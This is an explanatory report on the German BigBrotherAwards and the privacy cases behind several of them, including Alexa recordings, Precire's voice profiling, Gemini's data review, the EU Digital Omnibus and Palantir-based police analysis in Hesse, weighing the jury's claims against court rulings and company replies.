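# The German BigBrotherAwards for algorithmic, data-mining and AI-driven systems

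## What are the German BigBrotherAwards, and who decides who gets one?

The BigBrotherAwards are negative prizes for companies, authorities and politicians who a jury believes have violated people's privacy. The digital rights association Digitalcourage has organised the German awards since 2000 and presents them at a public gala in Bielefeld. The name comes from George Orwell's novel *1984*. Several awards since 2018 concern systems that listen to people, film them or search their data for patterns. Amazon received one for its voice assistant Alexa, Tesla for its cars, and the interior minister of Hesse for police software from the US company Palantir.

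Simon Davies of the British campaign group Privacy International started the awards in 1998, according to a netzpolitik.org article in the Internationale Liga für Menschenrechte's *Medienspiegel (Auswahl) anlässlich der Verleihung der BigBrotherAwards 2018* (2018), a collection of press reports. Campaigners in 19 countries have given such awards at some point, but most stopped long ago. Borchers (2025) recounts in *Data protection over the long haul* that the German series began in a small cellar with a prize for Berlin's interior senator, who wanted to extend telephone surveillance with IMSI catchers, devices that locate and tap nearby mobile phones.

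Digitalcourage was founded in 1987 and was called FoeBuD until 2012. In its *Transparenzbericht*, it reports an income of about €1.3 million for 2023, mostly from donations (about €595,000) and membership fees (about €508,000). No single donor accounted for more than a tenth of the total. Digitalcourage campaigns on the same issues its jury judges. It is not a regulator and cannot make a company hand over documents, and an award has no legal effect.

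### From tip to gala

Anyone can propose a recipient. On their *Nominate* page, the organisers require only a name and a reason, though they also ask for links and other material. Informants may stay anonymous, but the jury then cannot ask them questions. Digitalcourage also collects tips in person. At the 2025 congress of the Chaos Computer Club, Europe's largest hacker association, it invited anyone with insider knowledge or "incriminating logs" to stop by.

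The jury then does its own research and chooses the winners. Its criteria are broad, covering those who "in a prominent and sustained way" invade privacy, sell personal data or use it for something other than its original purpose. The BigBrotherAwards (2026) jury had four regular members: the lawyer Elisabeth Niekrenz, the former data protection commissioner of Schleswig-Holstein Thilo Weichert, the software developer Frank Rosengart of the Chaos Computer Club, and Rena Tangens, co-founder of Digitalcourage. A guest speaker and a youth group also contributed. Weichert chairs Digitalcourage and Tangens is its policy director, so half of the regular jury holds office in the association that runs the prize.

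Journalists learn the recipients' names before the public does. The BigBrotherAwards' *Anmeldung zur Pressekonferenz 2022* (2022) shows that the organisers briefed the press on a Tuesday that year, under an embargo that ended when the gala began on Friday evening. At the gala, a juror or guest gives the award speech (*Laudatio*), which explains the reasons for the award, and the organisers publish the text.

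Recipients may collect the prize in person, but few do. In 2002 Microsoft sent its data protection officer, who defended the company on stage. Rolf Gössner, a lawyer who sat on the BigBrotherAwards jury from the start until 2021, said in a 2018 interview that Microsoft, Telekom and the retailer Metro had all turned up, promised to do better and partly kept that promise. He said he had seen no self-criticism from state bodies. The organisers follow up cases in short BigBrotherAwards *Updates* on their own site. When the logistics firm PLT defended itself by letter in 2017, the organisers reported this and, in the headline, accused the firm of citing invalid legal provisions.

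The organisers credit the awards with having effects, but some of these claims should be treated with caution. For example, they point out that the fashion chain H&M received a €35 million fine two weeks after its 2020 award. No authority builds a case of that size in two weeks, so the proceedings must have been well under way before the gala.

### padeluun's part, and the other speakers

padeluun, an artist who writes his name in lower case, is a co-founder of Digitalcourage. He also spent three years as an expert on the German parliament's commission of inquiry into the internet and digital society, according to C3VOC's *padeluun*, a conference biography. He was on the jury in 2018, when he gave the speech on Alexa, and still in 2024, when the BigBrotherAwards' *Into the surveillance mosaic with German Railways, Health Data Spaces, and Beeps* (2024) lists him as juror and as speaker on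 the railway company Deutsche Bahn.

He no longer sits on the jury. He was not among the members that the BigBrotherAwards (2025) announced for the following year, nor was he on the jury of September 2026. He has been artistic lead of Digitalcourage since 2024, and he contributed a poem to the 2026 gala, "The Total Account", about how individual cameras, laws and databases add up to an infrastructure of control.

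People often attach padeluun's name to the awards as a whole, but the speeches on automated systems came from several people with different specialities:

| Year | Recipient | System | Speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Amazon | Alexa, a voice assistant | padeluun |
| 2018 | Soma Analytics | Kelaa, an app that estimates employees' stress | Peter Wedde |
| 2019 | Precire Technologies | Software that analyses the speech of job applicants and callers | Rena Tangens |
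| 2019 | Peter Beuth, interior minister of Hesse | hessenDATA, the police version of Palantir's Gotham | Rolf Gössner |
| 2020 | Tesla | Cars with built-in cameras | Thilo Weichert |
| 2025 | Google | Gemini, an AI assistant on Android phones | Frank Rosengart |

Another 2020 award, in the education category, went jointly to the company BrainCo and the Leibniz Science Campus in Tübingen, a research network. They were developing headbands for pupils that record EEG, the faint electrical activity that electrodes pick up on the scalp. The organisers wrote that the headbands "allegedly" measure concentration. The headbands are objectionable whether or not they work, because the school would either be monitoring children's attention through their brain activity or judging them by meaningless data. *"Historical amnesia" shocks the most*, the BigBrotherAwards' report on that year's audience poll,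 ranks the headbands among the awards that worried people, behind a planned lifelong identification number for every resident, the subject of padeluun's 2020 speech.

### The legal ideas behind the speeches

Most of the speeches rest on a few legal ideas, the first of which is personal data. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, this means any information about a person who can be identified, directly or by combining sources. Names, voice recordings and number plates are all personal data. Properly anonymous data fall outside the law, which is why companies like to describe their data as anonymous and why jurors often dispute the claim.

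The GDPR has applied since 25 May 2018, five weeks after that year's gala. It requires anyone who processes personal data to have a legal ground, such as the person's consent, a contract or a legitimate interest that outweighs the person's own. Health data have stricter protection. Consent must be freely given, and employees often can't refuse because they depend on their employer.

Purpose limitation is the rule that personal data may be used only for the purpose for which they were collected, unless a law allows otherwise. For example, an app might record how badly an employee sleeps in order to suggest breathing exercises. If the employer later uses the same records to decide whom to dismiss, that new use needs its own justification. The rule most restricts systems that pool data from many places, because they are useful for combining data collected for separate reasons.

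The right to informational self-determination is older than the GDPR and specifically German. The Federal Constitutional Court derived it in 1983, in a judgment on the national census, from human dignity and the right to develop one's personality freely. It means that everyone may decide, in principle, who uses their personal data and for what. The judges reasoned that people who cannot tell what others know about them may avoid conspicuous behaviour, and that this harms democracy. Parliament can restrict the right by a clear and proportionate law. The right matters most for police software, because data processing by the police to prevent or prosecute crime falls largely outside the GDPR.

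Jurors can cite all of this in an award speech without proving a breach. They are often lawyers, but they speak as critics and hear no defence before they announce their choice.

### Soma Analytics and the missing phone call

That last point is the main objection to the procedure, and Soma Analytics, a start-up from Bruckmühl near Munich, raised it loudly in 2018. Employees installed Soma's app Kelaa on their phones. The app checked for signs of stress and suggested relaxation techniques, and the employer saw results for groups of staff on a "Kelaa Dashboard".

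Wedde, a professor of labour law in Frankfurt, called this the breaking of a taboo. In his award speech, *Soma Analytics* (BigBrotherAwards, 2018), he said the app evaluated movements during sleep (Soma invited users to take the phone to bed), typing behaviour, screen time, a questionnaire, and emotions in the voice during phone calls. Soma said the data employers saw was aggregated and anonymised. Wedde was suspicious because Soma also offered to find a company's most stressed departments, and in a small department it may be easy to identify individuals. He also saw no valid consent in Soma's legal notices.

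Part of Wedde's speech was guesswork. He did not know whether Kelaa also used step counts or listened to conversations other than phone calls, but said the jury would be surprised if Soma left such a source unused. He also conceded that he knew of no German employer using the app.

Soma's managing director, Johann Huber, responded the same day in a Spiegel Online report by Angela Gruber, which the Internationale Liga für Menschenrechte reprints in full. Huber said that nobody had contacted the company before the nomination to check the reasons, though "a simple enquiry" would have cleared the matter up, and that the organisers had given the press different reasons from those they gave Soma. He said the app had no access to the voice in phone calls, as its public privacy policy would have shown. According to Huber, Soma had once experimented with such a feature but dropped it over privacy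 concerns, and a second idea, voice analysis from recordings, had never left internal testing. When asked for its evidence, Digitalcourage pointed Spiegel to two links on Kelaa's website. Huber replied that the information there dated from 2013 and that he would update it.

Jürgen Frömmrich, a Green politician in Hesse, told Spiegel that his parliamentary group learned of its award from journalists' enquiries. The group shared a prize with its coalition partner, the CDU, for a planned law on the state's domestic intelligence service. His case is weaker than Soma's as a complaint about accuracy, because the jury could read the public bill, but it shows that journalists could learn of an award before its recipient did.

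Huber's account is hard to reconcile with Soma's own publicity. According to the project description on CORDIS, the EU's database of the research it funds, Kelaa detects stress from "speech and sleep patterns"; the funding call dates from 2016–2017. A trade profile, HRD Connect's *Soma Analytics win HR Innovator 2017*, mentions "novel (speech) biomarkers" and patented algorithms. In January 2019, nine months after Huber's denial, the genetic testing company Prenetics (2019) announced that it had bought Kelaa and described an app that analyses "voice emotion". However, Soma's EU report for August 2017 to August 2018, *The Smart Way to Beat Stress at Work* on CORDIS, does not mention speech, and it reports new privacy features ahead of the GDPR.

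A juror who read Soma's publicity in early 2018 had decent grounds for believing in the voice analysis, although advertising is poor evidence of what an app does and press releases can carry outdated text for years. But he did not have Soma's answer, which he could have requested by email. The organisers responded four days after the gala with an update. Its headline says that Soma had moved away from voice analysis, using the German verb form that marks a statement as someone else's claim. The sentence about phone calls is still in the published speech.

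None of this addresses Wedde's central complaint. Huber disputed the voice analysis, not the dashboard, and Soma told the EU that the system could identify "abnormal stress levels in specific departments". Soma also reported that, in a randomised trial with over 1,000 employees in seven organisations, those with the app had less stress and slept better than those still waiting for it. These benefits don't rule out the app giving employers too much information about their staff.

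Prenetics planned to offer Kelaa to insurers as well as employers, which would have shown stress data to another party with a financial interest in it. The app was last updated on 14 March 2019, according to AppAdvice's listing, *Kelaa Mental Resilience*.

### An award for judges

In 2025 the jury gave its prize for the world of work to courts for the first time, one of them the Administrative Court of Hanover. The case concerned Amazon's warehouse in Winsen, south of Hamburg. Workers there carry hand scanners that record which product goes into which basket or shelf, according to *Transkript Datenschutz Geburtstagsfolge* (2023), a podcast from the German research network DFN. Software then links each step to the worker's profile.

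The works council turned to Lower Saxony's data protection commissioner in 2017, according to Borchers. The commissioner found that Amazon was seriously interfering with workers' informational self-determination and prohibited it from continuously collecting performance data. Amazon sued. The judges held a hearing on the company's premises and overturned the order in February 2023, as Global Data Review reported. They reasoned that the measurements made "objective feedback" possible and that permanent storage served the workers' own interest in further training. The commissioner, Barbara Thiel, appealed, as Correctiv reported. She maintained that the workers' personality rights outweigh business interests (LfD Niedersachsen, *Urteil zur Beschäftigtendatenerhebung bei Amazon Winsen*, 2023).

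Soma's objection is weak here. The judges and the commissioner agreed that Amazon measured its workers continuously, but disagreed about whether the law allowed it. The jury sided with the commissioner. A court had already examined the facts, so an enquiry beforehand would hardly have changed them.

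## Why did Alexa and later language-based systems receive the award?

Amazon received the 2018 consumer protection award because it stored recordings of what people said to Alexa through Echo speakers, and whoever had set up the device could play them back months later. Precire's speech analysis and Google's Gemini received awards for related reasons. One of the 2026 awards was for an EU bill that would make it easier to train AI on personal data.

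### A request to Alexa in 2018

The Echo's microphones were always on, and software in the device compared every sound with the wake word, "Alexa". If someone said "Alexa, timer, 8 minutes", the device recorded the words after the wake word and sent them to Amazon. Amazon's servers turned the recording into text, interpreted the request and started the timer. Users could also ask Alexa to play music, order a product or open a "skill", an app from another company.

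The recording stayed on Amazon's servers after the timer rang. In his award speech, *Amazon Alexa*, padeluun (2018) described how the owner's phone app listed what Alexa had picked up as text, with the date and time, and could replay each recording.

The Echo sometimes activated without its wake word. In late 2017 the testing company TÜV Informationstechnik examined the Echo and Google's rival speaker for Germany's consumer advice centres (Verbraucherzentralen). Owners could choose "Echo" or "Amazon" as the wake word instead of "Alexa". According to the Verbraucherzentralen's *Auf Durchzug oder ganz Ohr?* (2018), the Echo also responded to "Alexandra", "Gecko" and "Ham wa schon", colloquial German for "we've already got that". It once recorded and transmitted background noise.

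The testers also found that the speaker exchanged data with Amazon even when nobody had spoken to it. They couldn't read the encrypted contents, but the number and timing of the data packets hardly changed when they switched the microphone off. A speaker that streamed conversations all day would presumably send much more with the microphone on, so the test is some evidence against constant eavesdropping. It can't rule out brief or delayed transmissions.

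### What padeluun objected to

padeluun didn't accuse Amazon of recording people secretly. He quoted a technician from the organisation Tactical Tech, who had told the weekly *Die Zeit* that encryption made it impossible to be sure. The jury's own guess was that Amazon would "probably stay on the safe side". padeluun thought that what the device was designed to do was bad enough.

His best-documented point is that whoever installed an Echo could play back what a partner, a child or a guest had said to it. padeluun advised counsellors of stalking victims to keep this in mind. The organisers go further in their summary, claiming that the recordings make it possible "to monitor everyone present in the home". That is too strong, since the app normally held only what followed a real or mistaken wake word. But a jealous partner could learn a good deal from such fragments, even if Amazon did nothing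 wrong.

Basic Thinking, a German technology site, reported Amazon's reply that all data were encrypted and that users could delete them at any time. This doesn't answer the point about playback. Encryption protects recordings from outsiders, but Amazon and the account holder can still listen to them. The account holder also controls deletion, so the person who might misuse the recordings decides whether to keep them. A guest has no access to the app.

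Much of the rest of the speech was a forecast based on patents. padeluun said that Amazon, Google and others held patents for telling speakers apart, recognising moods from voices and searching all audio for keywords that would trigger advertising. Someone who suggested going out for dinner might then hear Alexa offer a deal at a local restaurant. Companies patent many things they never build, an objection padeluun expected. He replied that he had heard it for thirty years and that much of what companies "would never" implement had since become normal.

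His forecast was partly right. Amazon had already introduced voice profiles, which tell members of a household apart, in the United States in 2017. In 2020 it launched Halo, a wristband that could rate its wearer's tone of voice, but withdrew it in 2023. *Your Echos are Heard* (2022), by Umar Iqbal and colleagues, found that Amazon used people's requests to Alexa to infer their interests and target advertisements. The study concerned what people deliberately said to the device. There is no good evidence that Amazon ever built the version in which Alexa scans ordinary conversation for sales opportunities.

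padeluun also blamed the buyers. He recalled that Sabine Leutheusser-Schnarrenberger had resigned as justice minister in 1996 because her party supported police bugging of private homes, and complained that people now paid to bring the bug in themselves. He had tried an Echo for a few days and liked it, but he asked his audience to set their alarms by hand for a few more years, until privacy was part of the design. Refusing to buy one protects only your own home, though. When visiting others, padeluun would call out an order for a hundred cans of ravioli and watch whether his hosts became nervous.

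### How the criticism of Alexa held up

The award's short statement said it was unclear who else could access the recordings. In April 2019, Bloomberg reported that thousands of Amazon staff and contractors around the world listened to Alexa recordings and transcribed them to improve the software. Some reviewed as many as 1,000 clips in a shift. They could see a customer's first name, account number and device serial number, but not the customer's full name and address. Amazon said they reviewed an extremely small sample under strict safeguards. In August 2019, it let customers opt out of this review. padeluun had not predicted the practice, but he was right that customers did not know who could listen.

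In 2020 a court in Regensburg became the first in Germany to admit Alexa recordings as evidence, according to the BigBrotherAwards' note *Alexa-Aufnahmen als Beweismittel zugelassen* (2020), which cites Bayerischer Rundfunk. Amazon voluntarily handed over the two recordings, which were made on the night of the crime. Many people would welcome their use to solve a serious crime, but the owner of an Echo doesn't expect a request for music to end up in a court file. This can only happen because Amazon keeps the recordings.

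In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission and Justice Department accused Amazon of keeping children's voice recordings indefinitely by default and of retaining transcripts after parents had asked it to delete the data. Amazon denied breaking the law but paid $25 million to settle. The case concerned an American law on children's privacy, and no court ruled on the accusations. If the accusations were correct, Amazon's reply that "users can delete them at any time" was untrue for some of the most sensitive recordings it held.

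In March 2025 Amazon withdrew a setting that kept recordings in the home by processing requests on the device. Only American customers with one of three Echo models set to English had been able to use it, so German owners never had the choice. Amazon said that very few eligible customers used the setting, and that it was making the change because of the computing needs of its new generative features. A month earlier it had announced Alexa+, a version built on large language models. Customers can still tell Amazon not to save their recordings, but they can no longer stop the recordings from being sent to its servers.

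Alexa+ is designed for longer conversations and can work with emails and documents that customers share with it. Most people reveal little by setting timers and requesting songs but more in long conversations with an assistant, so padeluun's concern about storage is more justified now than it was in 2018.

### Precire and the fifteen-minute job test

Precire Technologies, a company from Aachen, drew conclusions about people's character from how they spoke. Job applicants talked on the phone for about 15 minutes with a computer, which asked them to describe a typical Sunday or their last holiday, but the content of their answers mattered little. Tangens (2019), in *Communication*, reported that Precire claimed to split each recording into more than 500,000 components, including pitch, pauses, sentence length and how often the speaker said "I". The software then looked for similar speakers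 in a database of people who had taken psychological tests, and used those speakers' test results to rate the applicant.

More than 100 German companies reportedly used Precire, including Randstad, KPMG and Vodafone. When the journalist Eva Wolfangel tested it on herself, she scored 8 out of 9 for curiosity and 8 for agreeableness but was also rated "not very supportive". Tangens compared such profiles to horoscopes, which mix flattery and mild criticism so that everyone finds something that fits.

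Tangens relied mainly on Uwe Kanning, a professor of business psychology in Osnabrück, for her scientific objection. Kanning found no independent research on the method. The available studies were master's theses based on data that Precire had supplied, and the company kept its algorithm secret. Precire cited its own and external validation studies, and a book from the academic publisher Springer Gabler. Precire's new chief executive, Thomas Belker, had come from Talanx, an insurance group that used the software. He argued that a machine is fairer than a recruiter because an applicant's sex or skin colour doesn't affect its assessment.

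A program can apply the same criteria to all applicants and still assess them wrongly. It can also be biased even if it has no data on their sex. To find out what a good manager sounds like, Precire used YouTube speeches by board members of Germany's 30 largest listed companies, very few of whom were women.

Tangens is less convincing when she compares Precire's reliance on correlations without causes to hiring managers by shoe size. An employer can make good use of an unexplained correlation as long as it holds for new applicants. The problem with Precire was that outsiders couldn't check whether its correlations did. Tangens also noticed that the company contradicted itself. It dismissed psychological tests because applicants can guess the desired answers, even though it had trained its software to reproduce the results of such tests.

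Precire also sold its analysis to call centres. The software was supposed to show an agent during the call whether an angry customer really wanted to cancel or only wanted a discount. Co-founder Dirk Gratzel suggested in 2015 that it could help find out whether an insured person was depressed or lying about a claim. Tangens accepted that software might well detect stress, insecurity or a dialect, so this use worried her more than the job test. She called it a crime under section 201 of the German criminal code. That section punishes *unauthorised* recording of the spoken word, so whether it applies largely depends on whether the caller validly agreed.

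Tangens demanded a ban on using speech analysis to assess personality, emotions and motives. The EU's AI Act has partly met this demand since February 2025 by prohibiting systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education from biometric data such as the voice, except for medical and safety purposes. The European Commission's guidelines extend this to job applicants but allow call centres to analyse customers' emotions. The ban on inferring emotions also doesn't cover personality ratings like Wolfangel's. Precire later merged with other German firms into VIER, which sells software for call centres.

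### Gemini and the people who never agreed

Gemini has been replacing the older Google Assistant on Android phones. In his 2025 award speech, *Google*, Rosengart objected first to how it arrived. Most phones install updates automatically, so owners could find the new assistant practically overnight. The organisers' word "clandestinely" is an exaggeration, because Google had announced the change on its blog in March 2025. But few phone owners read that blog, and nobody asked their permission.

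Rosengart's second objection was that Gemini handles only simple tasks on the phone and sends the rest to Google's servers. According to Google's terms, human reviewers, including contractors, read and annotated some of the conversations to improve its AI models. Google could keep this material for up to three years. According to its help pages, Google separates reviewed conversations from the user's account and keeps them even if the user deletes the activity history.

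To show what the review work was like, Rosengart cited a *Guardian* report on overworked, badly paid staff at GlobalLogic, a Google contractor. Those workers mainly rated and moderated the output of Google's models. The report is good evidence of their working conditions, but it doesn't show that they read messages from German phones.

Reviewers are only part of the problem, because a language model can occasionally reproduce passages from its training data. Rosengart considered this unlikely for any particular conversation but pointed out that it had already happened. In 2023, for example, Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues got ChatGPT to output real people's contact details by asking it to repeat a single word forever. Google said it tries to filter personal data out of the training material. It also advised users not to enter anything confidential. Borchers noted that Rosengart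 quoted this advice with some pleasure. The advice is hard to follow with an assistant that can have access to a phone's messages, calendar and email.

Google had responded to similar criticism before the award. When it extended Gemini's access to calls and messaging apps in July 2025, it said that it does not review conversations or train on them if the user has switched off the activity setting, now called Keep Activity. It still stores these conversations for up to 72 hours. The setting is on by default for adults, and Rosengart complained that people had to search through several menus to object.

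The organisers' most serious charge was that the data "could include full chat histories", although the other people in those chats had never consented. Google contradicted the broadest reading of this in January 2026, when it said that Gemini does not train directly on users' Gmail inboxes but does use limited information such as their requests and the model's answers. Those answers can still contain someone else's health data, for example if a user asks Gemini to summarise a friend's message about an illness. The user can object in Google's settings, but the friend cannot and probably doesn't know that Gemini was involved.

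### The Digital Omnibus

In 2026 the European Commission received an award for its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. The BigBrotherAwards said the package treats personal data like unowned property for the benefit of big technology companies and advertisers. *Résultats des Big Brother Awards Allemagne 2026* (anubis, 2026) lists two main complaints: a narrower definition of personal data and permission to train AI without consent.

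The Commission published the package in November 2025. Information would count as personal only for a company that could realistically identify the person. The GDPR might then not cover an advertising firm's record of someone's browsing history if the firm has only a code number in place of a name. A new Article 88c would state that developing and operating AI can be a legitimate interest. Companies would not need consent unless another law requires it, but they would still have to weigh their interests against those of the people concerned, who could object without giving a reason. Another clause would permit some accidental inclusion of sensitive data, such as information about health or religion, in training material.

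The Commission wants to simplify and clarify the rules, according to Osborne Clarke's *Digital Omnibus package* (2026). Supporters say the package will save €5 billion by 2029, according to Rijo's *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (2026). There is also a practical case for the AI clauses, because a developer who collects billions of web pages can't ask everyone mentioned on them for consent or reliably find every reference to somebody's illness. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) supports both clauses.

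The bill would change the rules on AI training less than some critics suggest. Companies often rely on legitimate interest already to train AI on personal data, although lawyers dispute whether they may, as Cornelißen (2026) explained in *Daten-Omnibus*. The campaign group People vs Big Tech said that this use of data had been "illegal up until now", but in May 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused to stop Meta from training AI on public Facebook and Instagram posts on this basis. The bill would make the disputed argument an explicit rule, so objectors would find such cases harder to win.

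The EU's data protection authorities saw no need for the new rule. If lawmakers keep it, the authorities want clearer requirements for weighing interests, for the right to object and for informing people, according to the conference slides *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*. Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, joined in the criticism but found some of the Commission's simplifications useful (BlnBDI's *Europäische Datenschutzbehörden kritisieren Pläne der EU-Kommission*, 2026).

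People can hardly use their right to object if they don't know that a company has their data, for example because a friend gave their message to Gemini. Most people seem to want to be asked first. Palstra (2026) reported in *YouGov poll shows overwhelming majority of Europeans do not want Big Tech* that between 73% and 87% of respondents in a survey of six EU countries opposed training on personal data without prior permission, even with a later opt-out. People vs Big Tech commissioned the survey, and the question did not ask respondents to weigh any benefits of the bill.

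Less than a month after the gala, the EU member states' governments agreed on their own version of the Digital Omnibus. According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, they rejected the new definition of personal data, which was one of the award's two main targets. They kept the rule on AI training. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and the final text will depend on negotiations after that.

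## Why did the Palantir police software in Hesse receive the award, and what did the courts say?

Peter Beuth, then interior minister of Hesse, received the 2019 award for authorities because his police had bought analysis software from Palantir, a US company that started with money from the CIA. The software, hessenDATA, joins separate police databases and searches them for connections between people. In February 2023 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the law authorizing most of these searches was unconstitutional, but the court did not ban the software. The federal government now wants similar powers for its own police.

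### How a search in hessenDATA works

Hesse bought Palantir's Gotham program in 2017 and adapted it. The Federal Constitutional Court's judgment, *Automated data analysis* (2023), includes the best account of what went into the system, which came from the interior minister. Three databases fed it automatically: POLAS, which holds law enforcement data; ComVor, which manages the files of all police proceedings; and CRIME-ST, which stores data that may help in future investigations. The system also contained phone connection records, the contents of phones the police had seized, and internal police messages. Some of the connection records came from cell queries, which list every phone near a certain mast at a certain time.

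Officers could add other sources for a particular case, such as files from other states, wiretaps or, with a court order, data from social networks. The award speech *Peter Beuth* (Gössner, 2019) also listed population registers and the central database on foreigners.

An officer might start with a name, a number plate or a phone number. The software finds the same detail in other records and shows the people, places and objects connected with it. Depending on the data, the result can be a diagram of someone's contacts, a record of their movements or a personal file drawn from these records. By December 2022, the police used hessenDATA in about 14,000 cases a year, and 2,099 people had access to it.

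Suppose a woman tells the police about a burglary in the flat next door. ComVor stores her name, address and phone number because she is a witness. Two years later, detectives investigate a man for drug dealing. She once sold him a used bicycle, so her number is in the phone they seize from him. Both their phones also appear in a cell query for the evening of a street festival, when he was selling drugs nearby. A search for him shows her as a contact who was in the area at the time and has an entry in the police files. Every record is correct and she has done nothing wrong. Reading the entries carefully would rule her out, but a detective in a hurry might investigate her too.

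Botta (2026) argues in *Verfassungswidrige Superdatenbank* that merging the databases is already a serious interference with people's rights, because it puts the records of victims, witnesses and bystanders in a permanent pool even if nobody ever searches it.

### What Gössner knew and what he suspected

Gössner's main legal objection was that hessenDATA "abolished" purpose limitation, under which the police had kept data collected to solve crimes separate from data collected to prevent them. That is an exaggeration, because Hesse's police law still contained rules on purpose limitation. But the system made it technically easy to search all the data together, so much depended on how well officers followed those rules.

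He also feared that people would become suspects because they lived near a crime scene or happened to know the wrong person. A false lead could have serious consequences in Hesse because a 2018 law, the subject of the previous year's award, let the police use spyware and electronic tags against people who had not yet committed a crime.

The way the software reached its results was Palantir's trade secret, and Gössner complained that this put the software beyond democratic control. He cited the technical head of the state's data centre, who told a parliamentary inquiry that he could not see which data the system processed or who had access. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the police were responsible for the data and it is arguably good practice to stop the people who run the servers from reading police files.

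In his speech, Gössner said that up to six Palantir developers installed the software with their own laptops, ran it for the police and had access for maintenance. He said nobody could rule out that data had flowed to the United States, where the law can oblige companies to share information with the intelligence services. He had no evidence that this had happened. The servers stood in the state's own data centre under police watch, which makes a large leak less likely, but a developer with maintenance access might still have copied some data.

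His claim that the software could automatically retrieve information from Facebook, WhatsApp and other services was wrong, or at least went beyond the evidence. The minister told the court that the system had no direct access to social networks, because the police network was not connected to the internet for security reasons. Officers could still import social media data.

An official notice listed the value of Hesse's contract with Palantir as "€ 0.01 excluding VAT". The ministry admitted to Spiegel Online that this was not the real price but refused to disclose the actual figure, citing public safety. Gössner asked how a price could endanger anyone, and later events support him, since the public knows that North Rhine-Westphalia is paying Palantir €39 million. He also said that Hesse had tailored its requirements to Palantir so that competitors had no equal chance, but acknowledged that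 after months of parliamentary inquiry it was still unclear whether this broke procurement law.

### The case for the software

The state government argued that police miss important connections when their data is held in separate databases. When it proposed the legal basis for hessenDATA in 2018, it cited the National Socialist Underground (NSU), a neo-Nazi group that murdered ten people in several German states between 2000 and 2007. Police forces did fail to share information about the murders, but investigators also spent years looking for the killers among the victims' relatives and acquaintances. Software that maps a victim's contacts would not have corrected this mistake and might have produced more such false leads.

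Speed is a better argument for the software. Herbert Reul, the interior minister of North Rhine-Westphalia, says such software finds in minutes information that would otherwise take investigators weeks to collect. This matters most when the police are trying to stop an attack. The Hessian police called hessenDATA "a quantum leap in police work", and ntv's *Debatte über Polizei-Software „Hessendata“ wieder im Fokus* (2026) links the software to solving murders and child abuse cases. Such successes are plausible, but outsiders can't easily tell how many of these cases detectives would have solved without it.

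Palantir usually tells its critics that it supplies software and that its customers control their data. This addresses the fear that the company collects police data for itself, but it doesn't help the woman in the example, whose problem is what the police can do with the software.

### The judgment of February 2023

Section 25a of the Hessian police law let the police use automated data analysis either to avert a danger to certain important interests, such as people's lives, or as a precaution against a long list of serious crimes. The court ruled only on the precautionary ground, which accounted for about 12,000 of the 14,000 annual cases, and found it incompatible with the right to informational self-determination. It also struck down the equivalent clause in Hamburg, where the police had never used it.

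The Federal Constitutional Court's *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis* (2023), a summary of the ruling, explains that purpose limitation applies whenever the police reuse data. It adds that the analysis is a further interference in itself, because combining harmless records can reveal things about a person that none of the records contain. How serious the interference is depends on which data the police may include and which methods they may use.

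The Hessian law set almost no limits on either. It didn't distinguish between suspects and people with no connection to a crime, and its wording even allowed self-learning systems to predict how dangerous someone was. The judges held that a law must be assessed by what it permits, even though Hesse's police didn't have the technology for unlimited analysis. This now looks wise, because Palantir has since begun to sell a platform that connects AI models to Gotham.

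For such broad powers, the court required an "identifiable danger" to something particularly important, such as life or liberty. This means that facts must point to a particular threat, even if the police don't yet know exactly when or where it will occur. Hesse said its officers were already stricter than the law and used the software only after a crime, when they expected similar ones. The court found this insufficient. After one theft by a gang, for example, the police could have searched the system merely because further thefts seemed likely.

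The judges shared much of Gössner's concern about innocent people. They warned that the police could create comprehensive profiles "with just one click" and wrongly identify people as suspects. They also held that an interference is more serious when it is hard to trace how the software made its connections, which is close to his complaint about secret algorithms. They agreed that such a system needs clear rules on purpose limitation, but did not decide whether Hesse's were good enough, because the complainants had not argued this point in enough detail.

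The court did not examine the contract or Palantir's links with the CIA, although it mentioned the risk of unnoticed access when the police use software from private companies or other states. It accepted that automated data analysis helps to prevent serious crime and that no milder method works equally well. The police could keep using hessenDATA to avert dangers, and lawmakers could allow other uses with a lower threshold if they strictly limited the data and methods.

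The award probably had little to do with this outcome. Gössner cited an essay by Tobias Singelnstein in his argument about purpose limitation. Singelnstein is a law professor who also represented the people who took Hesse to court.

### Hesse's second attempt

The court let Hesse keep the clause until 30 September 2023 under strict conditions. Officers had to explain each search in writing and could not use data from wiretaps, cell queries or undercover investigators. The governing parties, the CDU and the Greens, proposed a new version within five weeks of the judgment, and the state parliament asked legal experts for opinions (Hessischer Landtag, 2023). The new law dates from 29 June 2023 and gives three grounds for an analysis.

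Singelnstein has challenged all three before the same court. In *Stellungnahme des Chaos Computer Clubs an das Bundesverfassungsgericht zur automatisierten Datenanalyse*, a statement to the judges, Kurz, Leibfarth and Marx (2026) criticised the amended section for vague wording and for not specifying the methods of analysis. If they are right, Hesse has repeated one of the mistakes for which it lost in 2023.

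Other states also legislated. Bäuerle (2026), in *Neues Spiel, neues Glück*, describes a wave of new laws after the judgment and notes that constitutional complaints against two of them are pending. The court seems to have encouraged other governments to adopt automated data analysis by explaining how to write a valid law.

### Saxony's cameras and Faeser's security package

In 2024, the Saxon police under interior minister Armin Schuster also received a BigBrotherAward, for PerIS, a camera system that records passing vehicles and the faces of the people in them. Officers can then compare the faces with pictures of suspects, but to find one suspect the cameras must film everyone else on the road. The authorities relied on existing powers in the Code of Criminal Procedure and presented PerIS as a tool against serious crime, such as organised theft across the Polish border.

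In the same year, after several terrorist attacks, the federal government proposed a security package that included the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Verbesserung der Terrorismusbekämpfung*. The bill would have let the Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA) search the internet for faces and run automated data analysis. The minister responsible was Nancy Faeser, a Social Democrat who had praised the award to Beuth when she was in opposition in Hesse.

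She had only partly changed her mind. In 2023 she had stopped a plan to introduce Palantir's software for the federal police forces. She evidently objected more to the supplier than to the method, whereas most of Gössner's speech would apply to any supplier. The Bundesrat, which represents the state governments, blocked the bill, and the governing coalition collapsed soon afterwards.

### Dobrindt and the search for faces

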